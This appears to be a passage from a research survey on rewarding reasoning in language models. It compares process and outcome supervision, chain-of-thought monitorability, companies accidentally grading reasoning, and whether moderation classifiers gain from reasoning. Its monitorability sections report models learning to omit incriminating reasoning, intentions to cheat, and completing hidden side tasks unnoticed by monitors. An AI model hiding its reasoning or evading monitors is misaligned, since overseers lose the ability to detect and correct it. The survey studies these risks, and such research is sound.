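
### Labels for 800,000 steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with harder problems and far more human feedback. People marked each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The labellers mainly saw solutions that the current process reward model had rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because each had to contain a step the model had misjudged. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way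 made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked one with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority vote. On science and mathematics exams too recent to be in the models' training data, the process model reached 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%.

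These two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled version with smaller models. They used their large process reward model in place of human labellers and supplied three kinds of label for the same solutions:

- whether each step was correct, up to the first mistake
- whether the solution as a whole was correct, according to the large model
- whether the final answer matched the reference.

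Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, and the large model's overall verdicts did better than matching answers. Answer-matching did worse than those verdicts because it marks solutions as correct when they reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so lucky answers measurably hurt performance even in mathematics. Step labels still did better than the large model's verdicts, which had already filtered out most lucky answers, so knowing where a solution went wrong also helps.

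Lightman and colleagues think the apparent conflict with Uesato and colleagues comes from scale, with a little process supervision matching a lot of outcome supervision and more process supervision beating it. They call this a "negative alignment tax" because the method they consider safer also performed better. They say they do not know how far the result extends beyond mathematics. Later tests by Lee and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does, since the advantage of process supervision disappeared outside mathematics. Lightman and colleagues also used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, never to train the model that wrote them.

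### What an example with reasoning is worth

There is also a mathematical argument that seeing the reasoning can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) studies a learner that must find the correct rule among M candidates. Each rule maps an input to a label and a chain of thought. The learner sees examples from the correct rule, discards every candidate that disagrees with any of them, and picks one of those that remain. Only the label counts at test time.

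If the examples contain only labels, a rule that mislabels 5% of posts is hard to eliminate, because 95% of examples are consistent with it. If the examples include the reasoning, the rule also has to reproduce that. The keyword rule and the correct rule about offers may agree on nearly every label, but they give different reasons for many posts. Suppose a bad rule differs from the correct one, in its label or its reasoning, on a share q of inputs. It survives m examples with probability (1 − q)^m. Altabaa and colleagues define the CoT information, I(ε), as the smallest value of −ln(1 − q) among all rules whose labels are wrong more than a share ε of the time. The learner then needs at most

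m = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples to get its label error down to ε, except with probability δ. With labels alone, the standard formula has ε in place of I(ε). The ratio I(ε)/ε therefore measures how many label-only examples one example with reasoning is worth, and in this setting it is never less than 1.

With 1,000 candidate rules, a target error of 5% and a 5% chance of failure, the numerator is about 9.9, so labels alone require about 198 examples. If every rule with more than 5% label error differs from the correct rule, in label or reasoning, on at least 40% of posts, then I(ε) is at least −ln(0.6), or about 0.51. In that case, 20 examples with reasoning are enough, about a tenth as many.

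The ratio can be much larger. In one simulation, the rule was a simple machine that reads a string of ten symbols, moving from state to state, and then accepts or rejects the string. This is two-label classification in which the list of states is the reasoning. The theory predicted that an example with reasoning would be worth about 600 labels, and the measured gain was between 100 and 1,000. In another simulation, where each new symbol depended on a weighted sum of the previous eight, the predicted gain was a factor of six and the measured gain was about five. There is no gain when the reasoning is unrelated to the label.

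The theorem does not conflict with the finding of Jia and colleagues because their outcome-supervised learner has access to every reasoning trace, while the label-only learner here has access to none.

For the same reason, the theorem supports process rewards less strongly than it may appear to. It applies to a learner that sees correct reasoning, such as a model imitating an expert's worked examples. With a process reward, the model writes its own reasoning and a grader scores it. A score contains much less information than a worked example, and it may be wrong. The theorem supports supervised fine-tuning on good rationales, but it does not establish how much a fallible grader would help.

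Even correct rationales can do harm if none of the candidate rules can reproduce them. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case where some rule fits every label perfectly but no rule fits the reasoning. A learner that tries to match both then has no guarantee, while one that ignores the reasoning learns normally. A milder version could easily occur in moderation, where one moderator may write that the aimbot post names a price and another that it invites buyers to get in touch. Both reasons are sound, but a rule that has to produce one fixed explanation cannot match both.

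### Requiring a right answer and sound reasoning

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence for process rewards. Their paper, *PRIME*, introduces a set of 2,530 solutions for testing how well models grade reasoning in mathematics, science and engineering. Before building the set, they had people check model responses to 2,500 problems and found that 17% were "lucky guesses", with a right answer and a flawed derivation. They then trained two models with a reward of 1 if the answer was right and a grader found the reasoning sound, and 0 otherwise. In the aimbot example, only rollout A would earn this reward. B would lose its undeserved reward, but D would still get nothing for its good argument because its label is wrong.

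The grader was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In the comparison runs, it checked only the answer. The averages below are for all seven tests.

| Test | 8B model, answer only | 8B model, answer and reasoning | 14B model, answer only | 14B model, answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.04% | 29.64% | 28.85% | 37.14% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.18% | 45.45% | 45.17% | 50.66% |
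| SuperGPQA | 26.91% | 31.00% | 41.26% | 31.60% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.90% | 66.12% | 68.86% | 69.61% |
| Average | 37.12% | 41.70% | 43.15% | 47.07% |

These gains are in the accuracy of the answers, which is more than Uesato and colleagues found. They are largest on competition mathematics, where an answer is hard to guess. The last three tests in the table are multiple-choice, so they are a little more like classification, and their results vary more. Scores rose by five to eight points on GPQA-Diamond and by about one on MMLU-Pro, but the larger model lost almost ten points on SuperGPQA. None of the tests has only two possible answers, and moderation policies leave more room than algebra does for argument about whether a step is correct.

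The grader recognised only 45.9% of the lucky guesses in *PRIME* as flawed. That figure probably understates its ability, because Wang and colleagues used the same model to select the solutions and kept only those on which its verdicts varied between attempts. If it caught the same share of a two-label classifier's flawed traces and never rejected a sound one, the share of rewards going to flawed reasoning in the opening example would fall from 36% to about 23%.

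A weaker grader can cancel the benefit. When Wang and colleagues used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to grade both the answer and the reasoning, the averages were 34.4% and 42.2%, lower than in the answer-only runs with the stronger grader. Some of that loss may come from misjudged answers, which a classifier's developer can avoid by comparing labels directly, but the quality of the reasoning grades would still depend on the grading model.

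## The case for leaving the reasoning ungraded

A better grader than the one in *PRIME* would catch more lucky guesses, but people who want to leave the reasoning ungraded object that grading can assess only the text of the reasoning. Even a perfect judge of soundness would give full marks to the earlier classifier that relies on the word "aimbot" but writes a good argument about prices and offers.

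Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) survey more than 250 papers in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. They conclude that if a model writes its reasons after it has in effect already decided, rewarding the text may improve how the reasoning looks without changing how the model decides.

Ungraded reasoning is also useful evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies and several outside groups, points out that label-only training affects the trace only through its contribution to the final answer. The trace can therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat on a task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the trace to a private space where the model can think without punishment.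 It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Across OpenAI's 24 test environments, monitors that read the reasoning nearly always did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's real reasoning might appear in its trace. The first is necessity, because a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token, so it has to do part of a long calculation in the written text. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Propensity is less reliable than necessity because training can change this habit even if the task stays the same.

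Suppose the forum's developers find traces that read "This account is two days old, so it is probably a scammer", and add a judge that marks such traces down. The model can raise its score by ignoring the account's age or by using it without mentioning it, and the judge rewards both equally. In the second case, the developers lose the sentence that alerted them to the problem. Models have learned to omit incriminating reasoning under such training.

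Korbak and colleagues accept that process rewards might make models reason more safely and might help with tasks whose results are hard to check. They think a developer could reasonably use such a reward if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and only slightly reduced monitorability.

### Which answers a grader prefers

To support their argument, Pan and colleagues claim that models trained with rewards on the whole chain of thought prefer unfaithful responses to faithful ones. The claim comes from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), but the experiment in that paper showed something narrower.

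Chua and Evans added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option D. When a cue changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning cited it as an influence. For the professor cue, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. R1's training mostly rewarded correct answers, while developers of ordinary chat models have usually rewarded the whole response, including the reasoning. That difference might explain the gap, but the two kinds of model also differ in other ways. For example, the reasoning models often wrote two to five times as much.

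To test the explanation, Chua and Evans sampled more responses from the reasoning models and paired responses that gave the same answer to the same question, only one of which disclosed the cue's influence. They had no access to the companies' reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to rate each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions. The response that omitted the influence won between 63% and 71% of the time, excluding draws, depending on which model had written the pair. It would have won more often, in 69% to 82% of cases, under a rule that always chose the shorter response. A reward based only on the label would have scored both responses in each pair equally.

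Chua and Evans did not train any model on these ratings. They found a preference in one stand-in grader, GPT-4o, and training could pass that preference on to a model. They call this evidence indirect, and it does not show that grading reduced how often a model admits to using a cue. GPT-4o also had no information showing that the cue had changed the answer, so it may have treated honest admissions as confusion.

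The preference would matter in GRPO even if it were slight. Suppose two rollouts both label the aimbot post correctly because the account is new. One gives that reason, and the other gives the standard argument about offers. With a label-only reward, both get 1 and their advantages are zero. If a judge of soundness gives the first 0 and the second 1, the advantages become −1 and +1, and training pushes the model away from the honest trace.

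### Reasoning that companies graded by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic both had policies against grading the reasoning of their models, and in 2026 both disclosed that they had done it by mistake. Anthropic (2025) had stated in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 that it still did not train on the chain of thought. In April 2026, in a risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the reasoning. In some of these cases the code included preference models, which score how good a response seems.

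The error occurred only in office tasks, tasks in which the model operates a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test of that ability, the model completed a hidden side task unnoticed in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Mythos Preview differs from those models in many other ways, so the rise cannot be attributed to the error.

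Redwood Research, an AI safety group, criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) Redwood counted three incidents, including an earlier error that exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6 and a case of unclear priorities with Opus 4. It argued that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the largest incident, which affected 8% of episodes. A random sample of that size would miss such a fault only about once in 4,000 tries. Redwood also suggested an automatic check, equally suitable for classifiers, in which the developer changes only the reasoning and sees whether the reward changes.

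The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that a new automated scan had found graded reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and for GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against grading reasoning because it still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would reduce monitorability.

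Redwood saw a draft of the disclosure and published an assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of rollouts. OpenAI's evidence was of three kinds:

- Letting the grader see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards it gave.
- Monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
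- In experiments where OpenAI graded reasoning on purpose, several properties of the reasoning did not change. All but one of these experiments graded more samples than the accidents had.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI, judging that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. Its remaining doubts were about rare behaviour. If GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned unwanted goals in 0.1% of the graded rollouts, and the grader had marked down only those, that would be 15 rollouts in every million (the review gives a figure ten times too high), far too few to show up in an average score. But the training run was so large that even this fraction might exceed the amount of training in most published experiments on the subject. Redwood saw perhaps a 3% chance that the grading had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similar evidence.

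The deliberate experiments are weaker evidence on this than their size suggests, because they measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood thinks training may change admissions of unwanted goals at a different rate. It also expects that even if the models had learned not to mention such goals, their reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action in progress.

These incidents show that a modest amount of accidental grading need not cause an obvious collapse in monitorability. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when a developer grades the reasoning in every rollout, as *PRIME* did. Accidental exposure continues to attract attention, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, has a section headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

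### What label-only training does to monitorability

If grading the reasoning is risky, it matters whether label-only training keeps the reasoning informative. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied this early rise in two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They trained both with GRPO and rewarded only accuracy and format.

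In their main test, another model, the monitor, read the reasoning on questions with added hints and judged whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% scores 0.60, and one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25. The table shows average gains for the two models on science, code and general-knowledge questions. The last column shows the further change from the best score in the first 300 steps.

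| Training data | Gain in first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instructions | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Rewarding only the answer can make a model's reasoning more monitorable, but the effect depends heavily on the training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science questions alone made it considerably less monitorable on code, even though the reward did not grade the reasoning. The difficulty of the problems also mattered. When Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics problems it usually solved, its monitorability score averaged 0.39, compared with 0.21 when they used problems it seldom solved. The lower score was below that of the coin-tossing monitor. Greater accuracy did not reliably bring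 greater monitorability.

The good result for instruction-following data is mildly encouraging for moderation, since a policy is also a set of instructions. But Xiong and colleagues trained on no moderation data, and their explanation of the gains is less encouraging. As monitorability rose, responses tended to become more predictable and attention to the question tended to increase, while attention from the answer back to the reasoning tended to fall. A model could therefore mention a hint more often without relying any more on its written reasoning, although separate tests that altered the reasoning mostly agreed with the monitorability scores for Qwen3-4B.

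Other evidence suggests that leaving the reasoning ungraded does not fully preserve its monitorability. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that grading only a model's outputs can also make its reasoning less revealing. Redwood suspects that this kind of indirect pressure, along with imitation of earlier models' responses, may have affected monitorability more than the accidents did. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Pre-release tests described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, also indicate that several properties that make AI systems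 monitorable are weakening. In September 2026, Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* reported safety researchers' view that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

These trends weaken the case for giving up a useful process reward, because the evidence in the reasoning may fade even if the reasoning is left ungraded. They could equally be a reason to avoid weakening that evidence further by grading the reasoning.

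### Whether a classifier has anything to hide

Korbak and colleagues worry most about agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running code or operating other software. An agent might plan a harmful action over many steps, and its reasoning might be the only early warning. A moderation classifier doesn't make long plans, and its developer can compare its labels with those of human moderators whatever the reasoning contains.

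A monitor reads an agent's reasoning for signs of bad intent, while a moderator handling an appeal reads a classifier's reasoning to check whether the policy supports the decision. Invented policy language, which OpenAI warns about in gpt-oss-safeguard, is simply a defect to that moderator, and grading the reasoning might reduce it.

This is a good reply to the fear of hidden plans, but a classifier can still use a shortcut that its reasoning doesn't mention. It might rely on an account's age or a writer's dialect, and the labels will not reveal this on posts where the shortcut leads to the same label the moderators chose. Chua and Evans ran their test on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to classification than to an agent's work. OpenAI also found very low monitorability on Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear.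 Scruples uses people's moral judgments of real-life anecdotes, so it too is fairly close to a labelling task.

Short classification tasks also lack the stronger of the two reasons for trusting a trace, which is that the model needs to write out its reasoning to do the task. A model that can recognise an advert without writing anything down reveals its real reasons only out of habit. Redwood believes training on the reasoning mostly changes this habit and has less effect on what a model can do without visible reasoning. A classifier's reasoning may therefore be less important than an agent's for preventing disasters, and training may more easily make it unreliable.

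The reply weakens further if the classifier's reasoning is used to train other models. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview learned partly by imitating earlier models, in a chain that goes back to models with some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. A developer who trains a general assistant on a classifier's graded traces could pass on the habits in those traces in the same way.

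### Rewarding correct judgments and penalising unwanted thoughts

Korbak and colleagues list both rewards for valid reasoning steps and rewards for avoiding offensive content as examples of direct pressure on the reasoning. These create different incentives, because a model can avoid a penalty for an unwanted thought by not writing it down, but must write something true to earn a reward for a correct intermediate judgment.

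Suppose moderators have recorded whether each forum post concerns cheating software, names a price and invites buyers. The developer rewards the classifier for answering these three questions correctly and ignores the rest of the trace. The reward is the same whether or not the trace mentions that the account is two days old, so it does little to train the classifier to hide the shortcut.

However, the classifier could still fill in the three answers correctly without using them, and choose the label from the keyword "aimbot" instead. Its trace would then look more trustworthy than before, and a moderator might stop checking. This false reassurance is the main danger, and testing whether the reasoning affects the label can detect it.

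A judge that scores the soundness of the whole trace carries more of the original risk. It marks down "This account is two days old" because the policy has no rule about account age, so it penalises an honest admission even though its developer only wanted better arguments. The effect on monitorability depends on what the reward measures, and some rewards may improve it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports gains from rewarding reasoning that is informative about the model's output.

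A direct test would train four copies of one classifier on the same posts, each with a different reward. The first would be rewarded only for the label, the second for intermediate judgments that pass a check, and the third for the soundness of the whole trace, while the fourth would be penalized for mentioning account age. In the training posts, account age would predict the label well enough to serve as a shortcut. Researchers would then change the age on new posts and count how often the label changed and, when it did, how often the reasoning cited age as an influence. If the label changed less often, the classifier would be relying less on the shortcut. If the label changed just as often but the reasoning cited age less, the reward would have taught the classifier to hide the influence.

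Each study above supplies only part of this. Chua and Evans measured a grader's preferences without training on them, Xiong and colleagues never rewarded the content of the reasoning, and Anthropic's error exposed the reasoning to a mixture of reward code. The amount of grading would also have to vary, because a classifier whose reasoning is scored on every rollout is under far more pressure than a model with 1.5% or 8% of its training affected.

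## Whether classifiers gain from reasoning at all

It makes sense to check whether reasoning helps a classifier before deciding how to reward that reasoning. Suppose the cheating forum trains one copy of its classifier to reason before labelling and another to output only "violates" or "allowed", and the two turn out equally accurate. A process reward could still improve the explanations that members and moderators read, but it would be unlikely to improve the labels much unless it produced far better reasoning than the model writes now. The forum would also be paying for the extra text on every post.

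Some researchers test whether reasoning helps a classifier by switching one model's reasoning on and off. Others train separate copies of a model with and without reasoning. The first method can overstate the benefit of reasoning, because a model that has learned to reason first may not have been trained to answer directly.

### Text classifiers trained with and without rationales

*GenCLS++* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on seven text-classification datasets. Four are public, covering sentiment, the purpose of an edit, app descriptions and news headlines, and the other three are private and mostly concern search queries. The best method trained the model to imitate correct labels and then applied reinforcement learning, with no reasoning at either stage. It improved accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by a relative 3.46% on average across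 the seven datasets.

The researchers compared training with and without rationales on only one dataset, which they chose because they expected it to need more reasoning than the others. In this dataset, the model reads a sentence before and after an edit and identifies the purpose of the edit. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept a rationale only if R1 reached the right label in all three attempts.

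| Training | Accuracy, label first | Accuracy, reason first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 30.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 62.3% |
| Imitation of reason, then label | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Imitation of labels alone | 76.6% | 69.8% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 85.9% | 85.6% |

Reasoning before classifying clearly helped the model at first, but the advantage disappeared once the model had learned the task from labels. The best results with and without reasoning differ by only about two examples in a thousand. This supports the claim that reasoning added nothing, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that classification works better without it.

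Imitating R1's rationales did more harm. The model reached 76.7% when the training responses gave the label before the rationale, 71.4% when the rationale came first, and 57.4% when a longer stretch of thinking preceded the rationale. Models that imitated rationales may also have been trained on fewer hard examples, since the filter removed those that R1 got wrong.

The reasons became shorter during reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on the label and the format, so a few words could earn the same reward as a full argument. The model that scored 85.6% may have been writing very little reasoning by the end of training. He et al. did not try rewarding the reasoning itself.

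### Image classifiers that skip the thinking

The result for text followed a similar one for images. In *CLS-RL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, on 11 datasets of cars, pets, textures, satellite photographs and the like, with four labelled images per class. One version had to write its thinking between tags and was rewarded for the right format and the right label. The other was told to answer directly and was rewarded only if its entire output matched the label, so it got no reward if it wrote any reasoning.

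The version without thinking averaged 84.4% accuracy, the version with thinking 81.3%, and supervised fine-tuning 70.7%. The version without thinking was more accurate than the version with it on nine datasets, equal on aircraft and less accurate on pets. The largest gap was on cars, where accuracy was 92.5% without thinking and 80.2% with it. On ImageNet, the two versions were almost equally accurate, but training took 94 minutes without thinking and 1,587 minutes with it.

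The thinking was often trivial. A typical trace was "This is a photo of" followed by the class name, which only gave the answer early. As in the text experiment, responses became shorter during training.

The same group extended the work to six tasks and more models in *To Think or Not To Think* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). On visual perception tasks, training without thinking matched or beat training with thinking at every model size they tried. They think weaker models write reasoning too poor to learn from. Responses whose final answer contradicted their reasoning were also less accurate than average. Inserting an empty thinking section into the prompt of a model trained to think recovered part of the gain from training without thinking, so some of the harm came from thinking too much when labelling and the rest from training.

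In *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, He, Tan and Peng (2026) taught models to place plants and animals in a biological taxonomy. They trained the models without thinking by default, citing the earlier result as their reason.

*On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (2025) tested a bonus that encouraged the model to think more, which is closer to a process reward. The bonus helped on complicated tasks but hurt performance on simple ones.

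### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Accuracy can hide a serious problem for a platform. Most classifiers can give a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a post is to break the rules, and the platform acts on posts that score above a threshold. Recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the false positive rate.

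Here is an invented example with 100 violating posts and 1,000 harmless ones.

| Threshold | Direct: violations caught | Direct: harmless posts flagged | Reasoning: violations caught | Reasoning: harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 150 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 74 | 70 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 10 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the reasoning classifier is better on both counts. But if the platform can accept a false positive rate of only 1%, or 10 harmless posts, the direct classifier has higher recall. It meets that limit at a threshold of 0.9, where its recall is 40%. The reasoning classifier gives very high scores to many harmless posts, so it meets the limit only at 0.999, where its recall is 14%.

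In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern in real models. They studied safety detection (deciding whether a prompt or reply is safe) and hallucination detection (deciding whether a supplied document supports an answer). For safety, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner, a dataset of labels with reasoning traces. For hallucinations, they used Lynx-8B, an existing model also trained on examples with reasoning.

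With reasoning on, the safety model had a recall of 76.9% and a false positive rate of 15.3% at the default threshold of 0.5. When the researchers raised the threshold until the false positive rate was 1%, recall fell to 13.8%. In hallucination detection, recall fell from 82.9% to 35.4% as the false positive rate went from 17.3% to 1%. Any classifier loses recall when the limit on false positives becomes so much stricter. Each comparison uses one reasoning model at two thresholds, so these drops don't measure the effect of reasoning.

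The effect of reasoning is visible when the versions with and without it have the same 1% limit. Without reasoning, recall was 40.0% in safety detection and 46.5% in hallucination detection. The table also includes three reasoning models tested without further training. The DeepSeek-R1 here is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the original DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Task and model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1%, direct | Recall at 1%, reasoning |
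|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Safety, QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| Safety, K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
| Safety, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |
| Hallucination, Lynx-8B | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Hallucination, QwQ-32B | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| Hallucination, K2-Think | 83.1% | 85.7% | 54.4% | 53.3% |
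| Hallucination, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 85.0% | 51.3% | 35.0% |

If the safety model's rates carried over to a platform with a million posts a day, 1% of them violations, the platform would flag about 151,000 harmless posts a day at a 15.3% false positive rate, too many for any moderation team to check. At a 1% false positive rate, it would flag 9,900 harmless posts and catch 4,000 of the 10,000 violations without reasoning, or 1,380 with it.

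The accuracy columns probably overstate the benefit of reasoning for the two fine-tuned models, because both had learned to reason before labelling. A fairer comparison would train two versions of the same base model that differ only in whether they reason. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) cites a study of this kind by Na, in which removing the reasoning did not change text moderation accuracy. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small label-only classifier performed about as well as a far larger reasoning model. The small classifier also had much higher recall at a strict false positive rate, so the pattern in *Reasoning's Razor* is not limited to models with their reasoning switched off.

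### Why reasoning pushes scores to extremes

Chegini and colleagues measured how a model's scores change as it reasons. They stopped the reasoning after each token, asked for the label, and recorded the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless prompt, that probability went from 9% to 99%. Averaged over many false positives, it rose steadily as the reasoning continued. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned safety model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, while direct answers produced more scores in the middle.

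A likely explanation is that the trace usually already contains the conclusion, which is how Meta's moderation team explained its own near-certain scores. The label that follows then gets a near-certain score even if the conclusion was doubtful, unless the score is averaged over several traces.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on how the classifier ranks posts, so making every score more extreme without changing the order would not affect it. Extreme scores lower recall when harmless posts score as high as real violations, because no threshold can then separate them.

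Two simpler remedies helped somewhat. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised QwQ-32B's recall on one safety dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%, but answering directly was still better overall. The other remedy was to average the scores from a direct answer and a reasoned one. In hallucination detection, the average generally did at least as well as the better of the two. In safety detection with ordinary language models, it was about as good as answering directly, so the reasoning took extra compute for little gain.

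Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked worse than using its token probabilities. At a false positive rate of 1% on the safety datasets, QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave an average recall of 15.5% with reasoning on and 10.0% with reasoning off. Token probabilities from the same prompts gave 16.8% with reasoning on and 30.6% with it off. A stated number takes few distinct values, which makes it hard to set a precise threshold.

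### Recognising a category and applying a rule

Some labelling tasks mainly require a model to recognise familiar cues, such as those that distinguish a sports headline from a business one, or one car from another. Other tasks require it to check several conditions and combine the results. Suppose the forum bans offers of cheating software unless the seller is a registered tester and the program works only offline. The classifier has to establish what the software does, whether the post is an offer, who the seller is and where the program works, and then apply the exception. Written reasoning lets it record those intermediate answers.

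The hallucination results in *Reasoning's Razor* fit this division fairly well. Reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 54.7% to 80.4% on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic over a passage, and from 60.2% to 89.5% on FinanceBench, which asks about company accounts. It lowered accuracy by about six points on PubMedQA and RAGTruth. Reasoning barely changed the accuracy of the three reasoning models in safety detection, where the question was simply whether a text was safe.

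Reasoning can also help under strict limits on false positives. On CovidQA, a set of questions about the coronavirus, it raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. With reasoning, the model already flagged only 2.4% of correct answers at the default threshold, so the stricter limit lowered its recall only a little. On FinanceBench, the gain at a 1% false positive rate was small, from 10.2% to 15.8%, but at a 5% rate, recall rose from 19.0% to 53.4%.

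*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with six reasoning strategies in newer models on five datasets, using only prompts and no training. The table shows how much a long reasoning trace changed each large model's macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

| Model | News topic | Question type | Film sentiment | Irony | Sarcasm |
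|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +1.9 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +4.9 | +2.4 | +0.9 | +6.7 | +10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.4 | −1.3 | +0.2 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| Kimi K2 | +2.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | +8.5 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.3 | −1.6 | +0.7 | −3.5 | −0.8 |

Reasoning mostly made little difference on news topics, question types and film reviews, where the wording usually reveals the label. On irony and sarcasm, where the literal meaning can mislead, three of the five models improved and two got worse. So the type of task does not determine whether reasoning helps, even among large models. Smaller models could lose a lot. For example, a short reasoning trace cut Llama-3.1-8B's sarcasm score from 62.1 to 52.2. Many of the reasoning strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

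These results support part of the division, since topic labelling is recognition and reasoning helped it little. But detecting sarcasm differs from applying a rule with several parts, and none of the five datasets contains a policy with conditions and exceptions. The gains might also shrink with training, as they did when classifying edit purposes in *GenCLS++*.

Safety benchmarks have a similar gap. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* offers two explanations for its result, which could both be true. Either current benchmarks are too easy to reward reasoning, or nobody has established that moderation needs it. A benchmark for detecting harmful text mostly tests recognition, so a good score is little evidence that a classifier can apply the forum's rule on testers and offline programs.

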